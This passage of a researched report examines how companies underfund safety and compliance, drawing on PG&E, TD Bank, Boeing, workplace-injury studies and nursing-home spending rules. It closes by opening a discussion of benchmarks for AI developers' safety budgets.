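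This is a reason to let a utility move money between risks, but PG&E was also taking money out of the pipelines. Over the three years, managers refused about $56 million of what staff had requested for maintenance and inspection, while the business took in about $110 million more than it needed to earn its authorised profit. The surplus was larger than the cut in every year, so PG&E could have granted every request and still earned more than the commission had authorised. The leaks and the corrosion work had to compete for the same crews because executives chose to keep the budget that small.

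The judge accepted O'Loughlin's distinction and used it against PG&E, reasoning that if the approved amount does not settle what a utility should spend, the commission could find a violation without knowing that amount. He held that the budget cuts from January 2008 until the day of the explosion went beyond ordinary management discretion and broke a state law requiring utilities to keep their service safe. This is a clearer case of deliberate underfunding than BP's, because PG&E's managers had an estimate of the minimum spending needed and approved less.

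### The penalty and the conviction

In April 2015 the commission voted 4–0 for a penalty of $1.6 billion, the largest against a utility in California's history, according to ABC30's *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion for deadly gas pipeline*. The penalty covered violations from three investigations, including one into PG&E's missing pipeline records. Two judges had proposed $1.4 billion, of which $950 million would have been a fine paid to the state. The commission voted instead on Picker's alternative, which required shareholders to spend $850 million on pipeline safety, refund $400 million to customers, pay a $300 million fine and put about $50 million into other remedies (California Public Utilities Commission, 2015). Utilities normally profit from what they invest in pipes, but Picker barred PG&E from profiting from this safety work.

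The penalty was about ten times the shortfall that Overland had calculated, so PG&E lost far more than it had saved. It is less certain that such a penalty would deter another company. The cuts of 2008–2010 averaged about $19 million a year. If a disaster could bring a $1.6 billion penalty, cuts of that size would still save money on average unless they raised the yearly chance of a disaster by about 1.2 percentage points or more. Victims' claims for damages would lower that threshold.

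A federal jury convicted PG&E in August 2016 of wilfully violating pipeline safety law and obstructing an official investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*. The safety charges concerned PG&E's records and inspections, so the jury did not have to decide whether the company had spent enough on safety. KQED reported that jurors found PG&E guilty on six of 12 charges and that it faced a fine of at most $3 million, although prosecutors had originally sought $562 million. The sentence included requirements to set up a compliance and ethics programme and spend up to $3 million on advertisements about its crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

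### Spending reports and the Camp Fire

In December 2014 the California Public Utilities Commission ordered the state's large utilities to report every year how their spending on reducing risk compared with the authorised amount. It settled the detailed requirements in April 2019. The California Public Utilities Commission (2025) reviewed PG&E's report for 2024, which also counts units of work. This is an improvement because a count of pipes inspected can show whether a utility spent less by hiring a cheaper contractor or by skipping inspections.

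The reports still rely on "imputed" approved costs, which are figures inferred from a decision that does not state them. The San Bruno audit failed for the same reason. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) recommends that the commission publish approved spending in a standard table. It also says that the commission does not regularly audit whether utilities spent money as authorised, though state law requires this, and that customers may pay for the same work more than once.

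In November 2018 a PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The fire is weak evidence about the spending reports, because the California Public Utilities Commission settled their requirements five months afterwards. It is stronger evidence that the earlier penalty and conviction had not made PG&E a safe company. The commission had already opened an inquiry into PG&E's safety culture because accidents kept happening after San Bruno.

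Better reports would not have been enough, because a utility can spend every approved dollar and still neglect its equipment if the approved budget was too small. To detect this, a regulator needs to see what the engineers asked for before their managers cut it. PG&E's records of those requests became public only after people had died.

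## TD Bank and Boeing: prosecutors examine the compliance budget

Prosecutors found that senior executives at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had enforced a rule against increasing the budget for fighting money laundering. In October 2024 the bank and its American parent company pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. They also accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* as true. It describes nearly ten years of budgets, meetings and staff messages. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, made further findings about staffing in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). TD neither admitted nor denied those findings.

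### What the monitoring does

Criminals who earn cash from drugs or fraud need to make it look legitimate, and American law requires banks to watch for this. A large bank runs its transactions through software with a set of rules called scenarios. One scenario might pick out businesses that deposit unusual amounts of cash. When a transaction matches a scenario, the software alerts an analyst, who reviews the transaction. If it still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to FinCEN. Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000 and name the person who carried it out.

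A monitoring scenario costs money to program, and analysts must then be paid to review its alerts. Almost all of the benefit goes to people outside the bank. BP's explosion damaged its own refinery, but money launderers are paying customers, and TD lost little by failing to notice them until the government did.

### A budget that did not grow

TD called its policy the "flat cost paradigm". Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget level from year to year, although the bank's revenue kept growing. TD spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while profits at its American bank rose by about 26%. According to FinCEN, TD knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers".

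TD's global head of anti-money-laundering and the officer in charge of its American programme both praised themselves in their annual self-assessments for staying within the flat budget. In 2019 the global head wrote to the executive responsible for that budget about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the American budget barely changed. That August, managers planning the next year's spending identified monitoring projects they could postpone to save money. TD never completed two of them, one of which would have made it easier to develop new monitoring scenarios.

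Managers at PG&E refused engineers' requests for money, but many requests at TD never reached the people who could approve them. FinCEN found that the programme's managers were slow to pass requests for resources up to senior executives and directors. In 2016 the head of investigations reported a shortage of more than a dozen full-time staff, but recommended waiting before hiring any. When a senior executive called the state of the programme "really concerning" in 2019, the global head proposed, among other things, finding ways to make investigations less rigorous. Comparing requests with approvals worked well at PG&E, but an auditor who did the same at TD would have underestimated the shortfall.

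Staff were more candid in messages to each other. In 2021 the lead technologist on the global anti-money-laundering team asked a manager on the team what "the bad guys" thought of the bank, and the manager replied "Easy target". Another employee wrote that the bank could not program a scenario properly and that a coder would cost too much.

### What went unmonitored

From about 2011, TD did not monitor domestic electronic payments between banks, most cheques, or transfers between its own accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Most of that money was probably legitimate, since these payments include wages and household bills, but TD never systematically checked whether it was safe to exclude them from monitoring. In 2012 it raised its risk rating for domestic electronic payments, largely because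 it was not monitoring them, and an executive then rejected a proposal to start.

TD admitted that it added no new scenarios from 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. After it began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, it eventually added those payments to two scenarios designed for bank wires. These raised an alert only if a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Zelle limited personal customers to $10,000 in 30 days, so Zelle payments could hardly ever trigger an alert. TD nevertheless told its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that it was monitoring Zelle.

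In 2011 the bank also switched off the scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them, but did not switch them back on until late 2022. During that time, a network posing as gold and jewellery dealers deposited more than $122 million in cash into one account without triggering any alerts. Prosecutors calculated that one of the disabled scenarios would have raised about 161 alerts on that account over 13 months, or about three a week. Reviewing those would have been very little work for an analyst, though the scenario would have raised alerts on honest businesses too.

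The largest network belonged to Da Ying Sze, who moved about $474 million through the bank and gave its employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. When one branch employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague answered "oh it 100% is". Branches did report Sze's network, but the team that received their reports was understaffed, partly because of the flat budget. It told several branches to stop reporting customers they had already reported.

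Three networks together laundered about $670 million through TD. After the bank decided to close a suspicious account, it took nearly four months on average to do so, because for much of the period a single employee reviewed thousands of requests a year. Customers whom TD had decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts before the bank closed them.

### How much of this was about money?

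A bigger budget would not have prevented all of TD's compliance failures. The officer in charge of the American programme received reports that singled out companies in Sze's network, but did not read them carefully because she thought other executives were receiving them too. Five branch employees helped launderers in return for bribes. TD planned to finish upgrading its monitoring software by October 2017 but took until December 2019, and it froze changes to its scenarios in the meantime. FinCEN concluded that severe underinvestment was one of the root causes of the software problems.

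The flat-cost policy covered every department, so executives did not single out the anti-money-laundering programme, just as BP's executives did not single out Texas City in 1999. By 2019, however, the executive responsible for the budget had read in an email that the bank was underspending, and the budget stayed flat. The underfunding was deliberate from then on, at the latest. TD was able to find the staff, since it nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering workforce in the six months to May 2024, once it was under investigation.

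Regulators had plenty of warning about TD's compliance problems. In 2013 TD paid $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million of suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme, and FinCEN's director criticised its poorly resourced and trained staff. In 2015 the OCC told the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. TD shelved its project to do this in 2016 for lack of resources and again in 2017, partly because of its cost. It told OCC examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that new monitoring scenarios were in development, but it never introduced them, and the examiners did not make it do so.

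### The penalties, the cap and the monitor

TD agreed to pay about $3.1 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). About $1.4 billion of this was a criminal fine, which prosecutors based on a rarely used provision that allows up to $500,000 for each day of a violation (Latham & Watkins, *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering*, 2024). At that rate, a violation lasting nearly ten years leads to a fine of about $1.8 billion, and a 20% discount for cooperation reduces it to roughly what TD paid. A daily fine gives companies a reason to fix violations sooner, because each further year of neglect adds about $180 million before any discount.

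The $3.1 billion in penalties, spread over the same period, comes to a little over $300 million a year. If TD had been certain of getting caught, the flat budget would have paid off only if it saved more than that. If TD had expected a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, saving just over $30 million a year would have been enough. The 2013 penalty was about 1% of the later total, so it gave the bank little reason to expect one that large.

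Once a firm has paid a fine, the fine also stops giving it a reason to comply. The OCC therefore capped the total assets of TD's two American banks, in addition to imposing $450 million of the penalties, according to OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024). If TD fails to fix its programme on time, the OCC can make it shrink its American assets by up to 7% a year, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. TD Bank had about $367 billion in assets and made $2.3 billion in 2023. If profits move in line with assets, forgoing 5% growth for a year costs it about $115 million in annual profit, and a 7% cut would cost about $160 million. The cost of the cap keeps rising until the regulator is satisfied. Because the cap limits growth, which TD's executives had put ahead of compliance, it gives executives who want the bank to grow a reason to fund the programme.

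TD must also accept an independent monitor, an outside expert who checks for three years whether the bank is keeping its promises and reports to both prosecutors and the bank's directors. FinCEN appointed its own monitor. The prosecutors' monitor can see records and interview staff, and must consider both the quality and the quantity of the bank's compliance resources. Under the flat-cost policy, managers could drop a project simply because of its price. Now TD can object that the monitor's recommendation is too expensive, but it must propose another way to achieve the same result. If the bank and the monitor cannot agree, prosecutors consider both sides.

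A monitor makes a shortfall easier to detect, which matters at a bank that had repeatedly told examiners about scenarios it never introduced. TD must also regularly assess what resources its programme needs and check that it has provided them. Anyone who fails to meet compliance requirements is now ineligible for a bonus, so managers have less reason to claim credit for a flat budget. The main weakness is that the monitor leaves after a fixed term, while the incentive to save money remains.

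### The "adequately resourced" test

Prosecutors look at compliance budgets as a matter of policy. Under the Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, updated in September 2024, they ask whether a company's programme is well designed, whether it is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively", and whether it works in practice.

To answer the second question, prosecutors consider whether compliance staff have enough money, seniority and access to data, and whether they can go directly to the board. They ask whether the company has turned down requests for resources, and why. They also compare the technology and money a company uses to find business with what it uses to detect misconduct. The guidance sets no minimum sum or share of revenue, so a company cannot know in advance exactly how much is enough.

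Prosecutors apply the test to the programme as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide how to resolve the case. Their answers affect whether they bring charges or settle, how large a penalty they seek, and whether they require a monitor. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) with TD cites the flat-cost policy as part of the evidence that the offence was pervasive, and the inadequate programme as another factor. Prosecutors also took account of the bank's new staff and technology, but they limited TD's credit for cooperating because it had failed to tell them about its largest monitoring gap.

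Because prosecutors look at the programme twice, a company can underfund compliance for years, spend heavily once investigators arrive, and get some credit for it. Prosecutors have good reason to reward repairs, which benefit the public, but the prospect of that reward makes early spending less urgent. The credit helped Boeing more than TD, which still had to plead guilty.

### Boeing's three agreements

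Boeing's original offence was fraud, and prosecutors did not accuse it of breaking the law by spending too little. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, about a flight-control system that contributed to the crashes. The FAA therefore relied on incomplete and inaccurate information when it decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing had no central compliance department at the time.

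In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing but agreed to defer the prosecution for three years while Boeing improved its compliance programme. In January 2024, just as that period was ending, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 had a mid-air emergency. In May the department said Boeing had broken the agreement.

The Department of Justice gave its reasons in the *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), and they concerned how Boeing built aircraft. When workers miss a step or do it badly, someone has to correct it later, out of sequence, which is harder and more likely to introduce defects. Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 identified out-of-sequence work as a risk that could lead it to deliver unairworthy aircraft. Prosecutors found that senior executives still prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over reducing this work. The compliance department had no part in the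 assessments. These are the prosecutors' conclusions, which Boeing did not adopt.

| Agreement | Fine | Required spending on compliance, quality and safety | Outside check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution, 2021 | $243.6 million | No minimum | No independent monitor | Prosecutors declared a breach in May 2024 |
| Guilty plea, July 2024 | A further $243.6 million | At least $455 million over three years | Independent monitor | Judge rejected it in December 2024 |
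| Non-prosecution, May 2025 | A further $243.6 million | At least $455 million, counted from July 2024 | Consultant chosen by Boeing | Judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

The 2025 agreement required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the families of those who died. Prosecutors justified the lighter terms partly by citing improvements in Boeing's compliance programme and closer supervision by the FAA.

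Boeing must prove how much it has spent at the start of the agreement's two-year term and at least every six months after that. Spending on carrying out the consultant's recommendations counts towards the total, but the consultant's own fees do not. At the end, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify that the company has met its compliance obligations, and they could face prosecution if the certification is false. These checks should show whether Boeing spent the money, but are less likely to show whether it would have done so without the agreement.

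### The families' objections

Many of the victims' families opposed the 2025 agreement. They argued that it was against the public interest, and that prosecutors had misled them about when the department would sign it and whether prosecutors could charge Boeing again later. They also objected to the 2021 agreement, which the department had negotiated without consulting them. Judge Reed O'Connor had ruled in 2023 that this failure to consult them violated their rights.

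O'Connor agreed with much of their criticism. In his November 2025 ruling, he said the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe. He contrasted the earlier plea deal's monitor with the new deal, which let Boeing use "a consultant of its own choosing" (quoted in the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). According to the legal news site The Texas Lawbook, he called prosecutors' argument that Boeing might win at trial "unserious" because they had a signed confession. He still dismissed the charge, because prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and he believed the law gave him no power to refuse.

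The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied the families' petitions in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It held that the dispute over the 2021 agreement was moot because the agreement no longer bound the department. It also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that it had no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the case was right. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

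Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 other families supported the deal and that dozens more did not oppose it, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The rulings leave the agreement in place, but they don't show that $455 million is enough, and the only judge who assessed the deal's effect on safety thought it inadequate.

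### What an ordered minimum buys

The sum is less demanding than it looks. Before the final text came out, Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* asked whether earlier increases in spending would count. Some do, because Boeing can include spending from the ten months before it signed. If the agreement runs until May 2027, the minimum is about $160 million a year. The main terms do not give Boeing's existing spending on these programmes or require it to spend more than before.

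If a company already spends $150 million a year on safety and quality, a court order to spend at least $160 million adds at most $10 million, and the company might cover that by relabelling some of its engineers' existing work. An order to spend $160 million on top of the previous budget would more than double spending, but someone would have to audit that budget first, which the San Bruno auditors found can be hard.

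A minimum can still be useful because it stops executives from cutting the budget below a set level in a bad year and gives safety managers a requirement to cite when others want savings. A well-designed minimum might have protected Texas City's budget from the cuts BP's executives sought in late 2004. A minimum works best where the problem is too little money and the regulator knows what the money should buy.

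Earlier orders have a mixed record at best. BP left many hazards at Texas City uncorrected after agreeing to fix them. California ordered PG&E to spend money on its pipelines, but the company's next major disaster came from a power line. Neither case shows what would have happened without the order. Rules that make nursing homes spend a minimum share of their income on care provide a better test because they apply to many homes at once.

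TD's terms look more promising than Boeing's. They require the bank to monitor its transactions, test its scenarios and let an outsider check the results, though they set no total for spending. The asset cap also makes delay expensive. This approach depends on regulators knowing what a good programme looks like, as they largely do in banking.

Boeing's $455 million minimum also leaves out much of the cost of fixing the problem that prosecutors described. To reduce out-of-sequence work, Boeing may have to hold aircraft back until workers have finished each step. Much of the cost of doing so comes from late deliveries, which do not appear in a safety budget, and Boeing could spend the full amount without slowing its production line.

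## What large data sets show: injuries at listed firms and care in nursing homes

Investigators examined BP, PG&E, TD Bank and Boeing because something had already gone wrong. Other firms may have cut spending as much without a disaster, so these few cases cannot show how common underfunding is or how much harm it usually does. Researchers have tried to measure both by comparing thousands of workplaces and nursing homes. Nursing homes are especially useful to study because governments pay most of their bills, collect their accounts and have tried to set by law how much they spend on care.

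### Injuries when money is tight

A firm's share price can fall sharply when it misses a profit forecast. eBay's fell 22% when its results for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below analysts' forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used OSHA's injury data for individual workplaces to test whether managers avoid such falls partly by compromising safety. Firms that met or just beat the forecast had an injury rate roughly 12% higher than firms that missed it or beat it comfortably, according to Magelssen (2017).

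Injury rates were higher at firms that landed just above a forecast than at firms on either side, so financial trouble alone does not explain the difference. If it did, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the highest rates. Caskey and Ozel also found that the extra injuries went with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, the kind managers can most easily postpone. But firms were not randomly assigned to land just above a forecast, and managers who chase forecasts may be careless about safety for other reasons.

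Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied firms that were short of cash, using data on 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between workplaces, such as those between a foundry and an office. When a parent company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratio typically varies), injuries per hour worked were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day's work were 6.5% higher.

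Injuries were linked to earlier debt but not to later debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the borrowing. Cash flow had no link with injuries in this comparison, so Cohn and Wardlaw turned to three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. They matched each affected workplace with a similar unaffected one and compared how injury rates changed. The table shows each result for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

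| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad | Those of firms with foreign profits | 8.7% lower after a gain in cash | Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate the size of the gain |
| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those of firms with large debts falling due | 11.9% higher after a loss of cash | The two groups' injury rates were already moving differently |
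| Swings in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% lower after a gain in cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, belonging to 19 firms |

None of the three events is convincing evidence alone, but a firm's exposure to one was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so a hidden factor would have had to produce the same pattern three times. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It reports more injuries after firms break the terms of their loans and lenders press them to cut costs.

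None of this research measures safety spending directly. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies do not generally track it, so researchers have to infer cuts from injuries. Recorded violations may be an even less reliable sign of cuts. An earlier, smaller study found that firms with more debt had fewer recorded safety violations, and Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that firms short of money may cut in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule.

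### Nursing homes after a private-equity purchase

Nursing-home patients are less able than workers to notice a cut and leave, because many are frail or confused and moving is risky. The average American nursing home gets 75% of its revenue from the government, at daily rates that do not depend on the quality of care, so a home that cuts care may lose little income.

Private-equity funds have strong reasons to cut costs. They buy companies largely with borrowed money, usually sell them within three to seven years, and pay their managers mainly through a share of the profit. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 nursing homes that these funds bought in 128 deals, alongside other for-profit homes. They followed 4.2 million Medicare patients who came for short stays, and counted deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it.

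A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes showed an increase in deaths of 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the acquired homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared patients who lived relatively near a private-equity home with those who lived further away. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the closest one belongs to a private-equity fund has little to do with how ill they are, so this comparison comes closer to assigning patients at random. They estimated that going to a private-equity home raised the risk of death by about two percentage points, or 11%, which implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

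Nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the bedside work, supplied about 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase. Hours from registered nurses, the most highly trained, rose by about 10%. One possible reason is that regulators watch registered nurses' hours closely. If so, managers cut the hours that nobody was measuring, much as the theory of managers' incentives predicts.

The staffing cuts are too small to account for most of the deaths. Using earlier research on nurse staffing, Gupta and colleagues calculated that the lost bedside hours would raise mortality by about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of their main estimate. The homes also followed care standards less closely and kept some short-stay patients longer, which brings in more Medicare money but may expose patients to more risk. An auditor who looked only at the nursing budget would have seen a fall of 2–2.5%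 and probably considered it minor.

The main weakness is that funds choose which homes to buy, favouring larger, urban homes with lower ratings. Death rates did not appear to be rising before the purchases, but the results may not apply to other homes. Some patients were unaffected or did slightly better. Research on other industries has found that workplace safety improves after private-equity purchases. Gupta and colleagues think that strong profit incentives do more harm in nursing homes than in other industries because patients cannot easily judge care and the government pays for it.

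The homes' reported net income did not change after a purchase, although their management fees, rent and interest payments all rose. In one of the largest deals, the Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes then had to pay rent on them. The chain eventually could not pay its rent and interest, and it entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

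### How a profitable home can look poor

An outside company bought ManorCare's buildings, but many owners sell a nursing home's building to another company they own. *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care* (Gandhi and Olenski, 2024) shows how this can hide profit.

Suppose a home takes in $10 million a year and earns a profit of $600,000. Its owner sets up a property company, which buys the building and rents it back to the home for $800,000 a year. Interest, tax and depreciation on the building come to $400,000, so the property company keeps the other $400,000. The owner then sets up a management company, which charges the home $700,000 for work that costs $500,000. The home now reports no profit, but the owner still makes $600,000 through the two companies.

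| Yearly amount | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Home's revenue | $10 million | $10 million |
| Direct care | $6.8 million | $6.8 million |
| Building | $0.4 million in ownership costs | $0.8 million in rent |
| Management | $0.5 million | $0.7 million in fees |
| Office and other costs | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Home's reported profit | $0.6 million | Nothing |
| Profit in the owner's other companies | Nothing | $0.6 million |

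Owners benefit when their nursing homes look poor. Many states consider homes' reported costs when they set payment rates, so higher costs can bring in more public money. Trade groups can also argue that homes cannot afford more staff. An owner can also sell the building to the property company for less than it is worth, deliberately making the home judgment-proof by leaving fewer assets for a neglected patient to claim in court. After such sales, homes spent 32% less on malpractice, entirely because they paid less for insurance.

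Gandhi and Olenski used accounts from Illinois, which has made homes report payments to related companies since 2000, to measure the hidden profit. They compared 83 homes that began renting from a related company, and 79 that began paying one for management, with homes that had not yet done so. Property costs jumped by 42% and management costs by about 25%. Gandhi and Olenski treat these increases as disguised profit because the buildings and their ultimate owners stayed the same and there was little sign that care had changed.

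Gandhi and Olenski estimate that 68% of the industry's profits in Illinois were hidden in 2019. The average home reported a profit of about $138,000 but, by their estimate, made about $428,000. These figures are uncertain because most Illinois homes already dealt with related companies when the data began, so Gandhi and Olenski had to assume that those homes inflated their payments about as much as the homes that started doing so later. They estimate that 36% of rent was really profit, but the share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 56%. They think most of these dealings with related companies are probably legal.

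They found no clear sign of inflated payments for therapy. A regulator can check therapy sessions against insurance claims and patient records, but nobody can easily count how much management a home has received. The same principle applies to California's reports on PG&E, which list units of work as well as dollars.

### New York's minimum shares

New York passed a law in 2021 meant to keep public money for nursing homes from going to owners instead of residents. Massachusetts and New Jersey had passed similar laws the year before, according to LTCCC's *New York's Direct Care Minimum Spending Ratio* (2022). New York homes must spend at least 70% of revenue on direct care, including 40% on staff who work with residents, and must hand over profits above roughly 5%.

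The New York State Senate's *Residential health care facilities; minimum direct resident care spending* (2024), the text of the law, addresses some of the tricks that Gandhi and Olenski describe. Rent, debt payments and most administration do not count as direct care, so an owner cannot meet the 70% share by inflating the rent. When the state works out whether profits are too high, it can ignore the part of any payment to a related company that exceeds market value. The law also discourages homes from relying on temporary agency nurses by not counting 15% of their cost as care spending.

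The home in the example spends 68% of its revenue on direct care, so it would owe the state $200,000, exactly what it would have cost to comply. If the home expects no further penalty and thinks there is any real chance that the state will not collect, it saves money on average by underspending.

More than 250 homes and trade groups sued in federal court before the law took effect, arguing that it was an unconstitutional taking of private property and conflicted with federal law, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *250+ New York nursing home owners file lawsuit to block staff requirements*. The governor delayed the rules for three months, until April 2022. In a separate case, a state appeals court held in June 2024 that the rules were constitutional to the extent they were ready for review, according to New York Appellate Digest's *The Public Health Law Regulations Controlling How Nursing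 Homes Must Allocate* (2024).

The minimum may have made little difference to many homes. When New York distributed money to help homes hire staff, it paid only those whose 2020 accounts already met the 70% and 40% shares. Most members of LeadingAge New York, which represents non-profit and public homes, qualified, so they were already doing what the law required.

The state also weakened the rule. Under a change signed in December 2023, a home that uses few agency nurses can exclude all its non-Medicaid revenue from the calculation. *The Great Reimbursement Race* (Martello and Lee, 2025), a presentation by two accountants to nursing-home administrators, gives the example of a 120-bed home for which the change cuts required spending on direct care from $8.4 million to $4.7 million. Nearly three years after the rules took effect, Martello and Lee still listed basic questions that the state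 had not answered, including how it would calculate compliance and when it would audit homes.

### Meeting a minimum on paper

Martello and Lee also advise homes whose accounts fall short. In one of their examples, a home misses the 70% share by $863,308. They suggest checking whether costs recorded under administration belong to another department. Office supplies used by the admissions staff and some marketing could move to the admissions department. Software, mobile phones and copiers could go to the departments that use them, and cable television could count as a resident activity. If a nursing supervisor sometimes does a ward nurse's work, part of the supervisor's salary could count towards the 40% share.

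A home can also lower the amount it must spend on care by reducing its reported revenue, for example by setting money aside for bills that patients may not pay. Each $100,000 taken off reported revenue lowers that amount by $70,000.

Much of this may be accurate bookkeeping, and Martello and Lee tell homes to document every change and keep their reports consistent. Their advice is not evidence that any home cheated. But the home in the earlier example could close its $200,000 gap this way without providing any more care. To determine how much of a reported increase was real, an auditor would have to examine hundreds of small allocations, many of them defensible.

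Health insurers in the United States must also spend a minimum share of their premiums on care, and Gandhi and Olenski cite accusations that some insurers overpay clinics and pharmacies they own so that more of the money counts as care. The effect of any minimum share depends on who decides what counts, and this would also apply to the proposal that AI developers devote a third of their research spending to safety.

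### The federal staffing minimum

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by counting hours instead of dollars. In 2024 the federal government required nursing homes to provide 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and to have a registered nurse on site at all times. KFF's *Texas Judge Overturns Controversial Nursing Facility Staffing Rule* cites an estimate that the rule would save 13,000 lives a year. Homes report their staffing from payroll records, and overhead such as a photocopier is harder to misreport as nursing hours than as a care expense.

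The industry said that homes could not afford the staffing standard. In its lawsuit, the main trade group cited accounts showing that nearly 60% of homes lost money on their operations, but Gandhi and Olenski found accounts of this kind misleading. They calculated that if Illinois homes had spent their hidden profits on registered nurses, the share meeting the registered nurse standard would have risen from 55% to 79%. Spending the money on aides instead would have raised the share meeting the aide standard from 15% to only 43%. The industry was therefore much richer than it claimed, but many homes would still have needed more money, and perhaps more workers than they could find.

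The requirement never took full effect. A federal court in Texas struck down two of its main provisions in 2025, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Federal Ruling on CMS Staffing Mandate Offers Relief for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025). The Trump administration repealed the national minimum that December, saying it overburdened rural and underserved areas, according to Crowell & Moring's *Emerging Legal Issues for Skilled Nursing Facilities in New York*. State staffing minimums still apply.

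### What inspections and publicity can do

Regulators can also check for hazards directly instead of regulating safety budgets. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, used random inspections by California's safety regulator to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

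Random selection makes this the strongest causal evidence in this section, because a workplace's safety record could not have affected whether it was inspected. The size of the effect is less certain, because the data are consistent with a fall in injuries as small as about 1%. The study also covers ordinary injuries, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters such as the Texas City explosion.

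Inspectors can reach only a small share of workplaces, but publicizing penalties can improve safety at others. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared what happened after penalties just above and just below that amount, since the violations should have been about equally serious. After a press release, other workplaces nearby broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

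Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried mainly about how their own workers would react. Nursing-home patients have much less power to react. The federal government publishes star ratings for nursing homes, but the research Gupta and colleagues review found that poor ratings had little or no effect on which homes patients chose.

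## How large an AI safety budget should be, and what competition does to it

Judging whether an AI developer underfunds safety requires a standard for how much is enough. PG&E had a regulator that approved its spending, and nursing homes have staffing standards. Frontier developers have neither, and the accidents that worry people most have never happened, so nobody can work out the right amount from past losses.

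Researchers have proposed two very different benchmarks for an AI safety budget, a share of research spending and a calculation of what society should pay to avoid extinction. Neither predicts what a developer will spend when rivals are close behind. Researchers try to predict that with a growing set of economic models.

### A third of research spending

In *Science* in 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A developer with a $30 billion research budget would then spend at least $10 billion on them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists the proposal among other commitments to safety.

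The rule is simple and needs no estimate of the risk. But a fixed share makes sense only if the need for safety work grows roughly in proportion to research spending, and if the last of those $10 billion still buys something useful. The rule also ranks a small developer that spends a fifth of its budget on safety below a huge one that spends a third, even if the huge one is building far more dangerous models.

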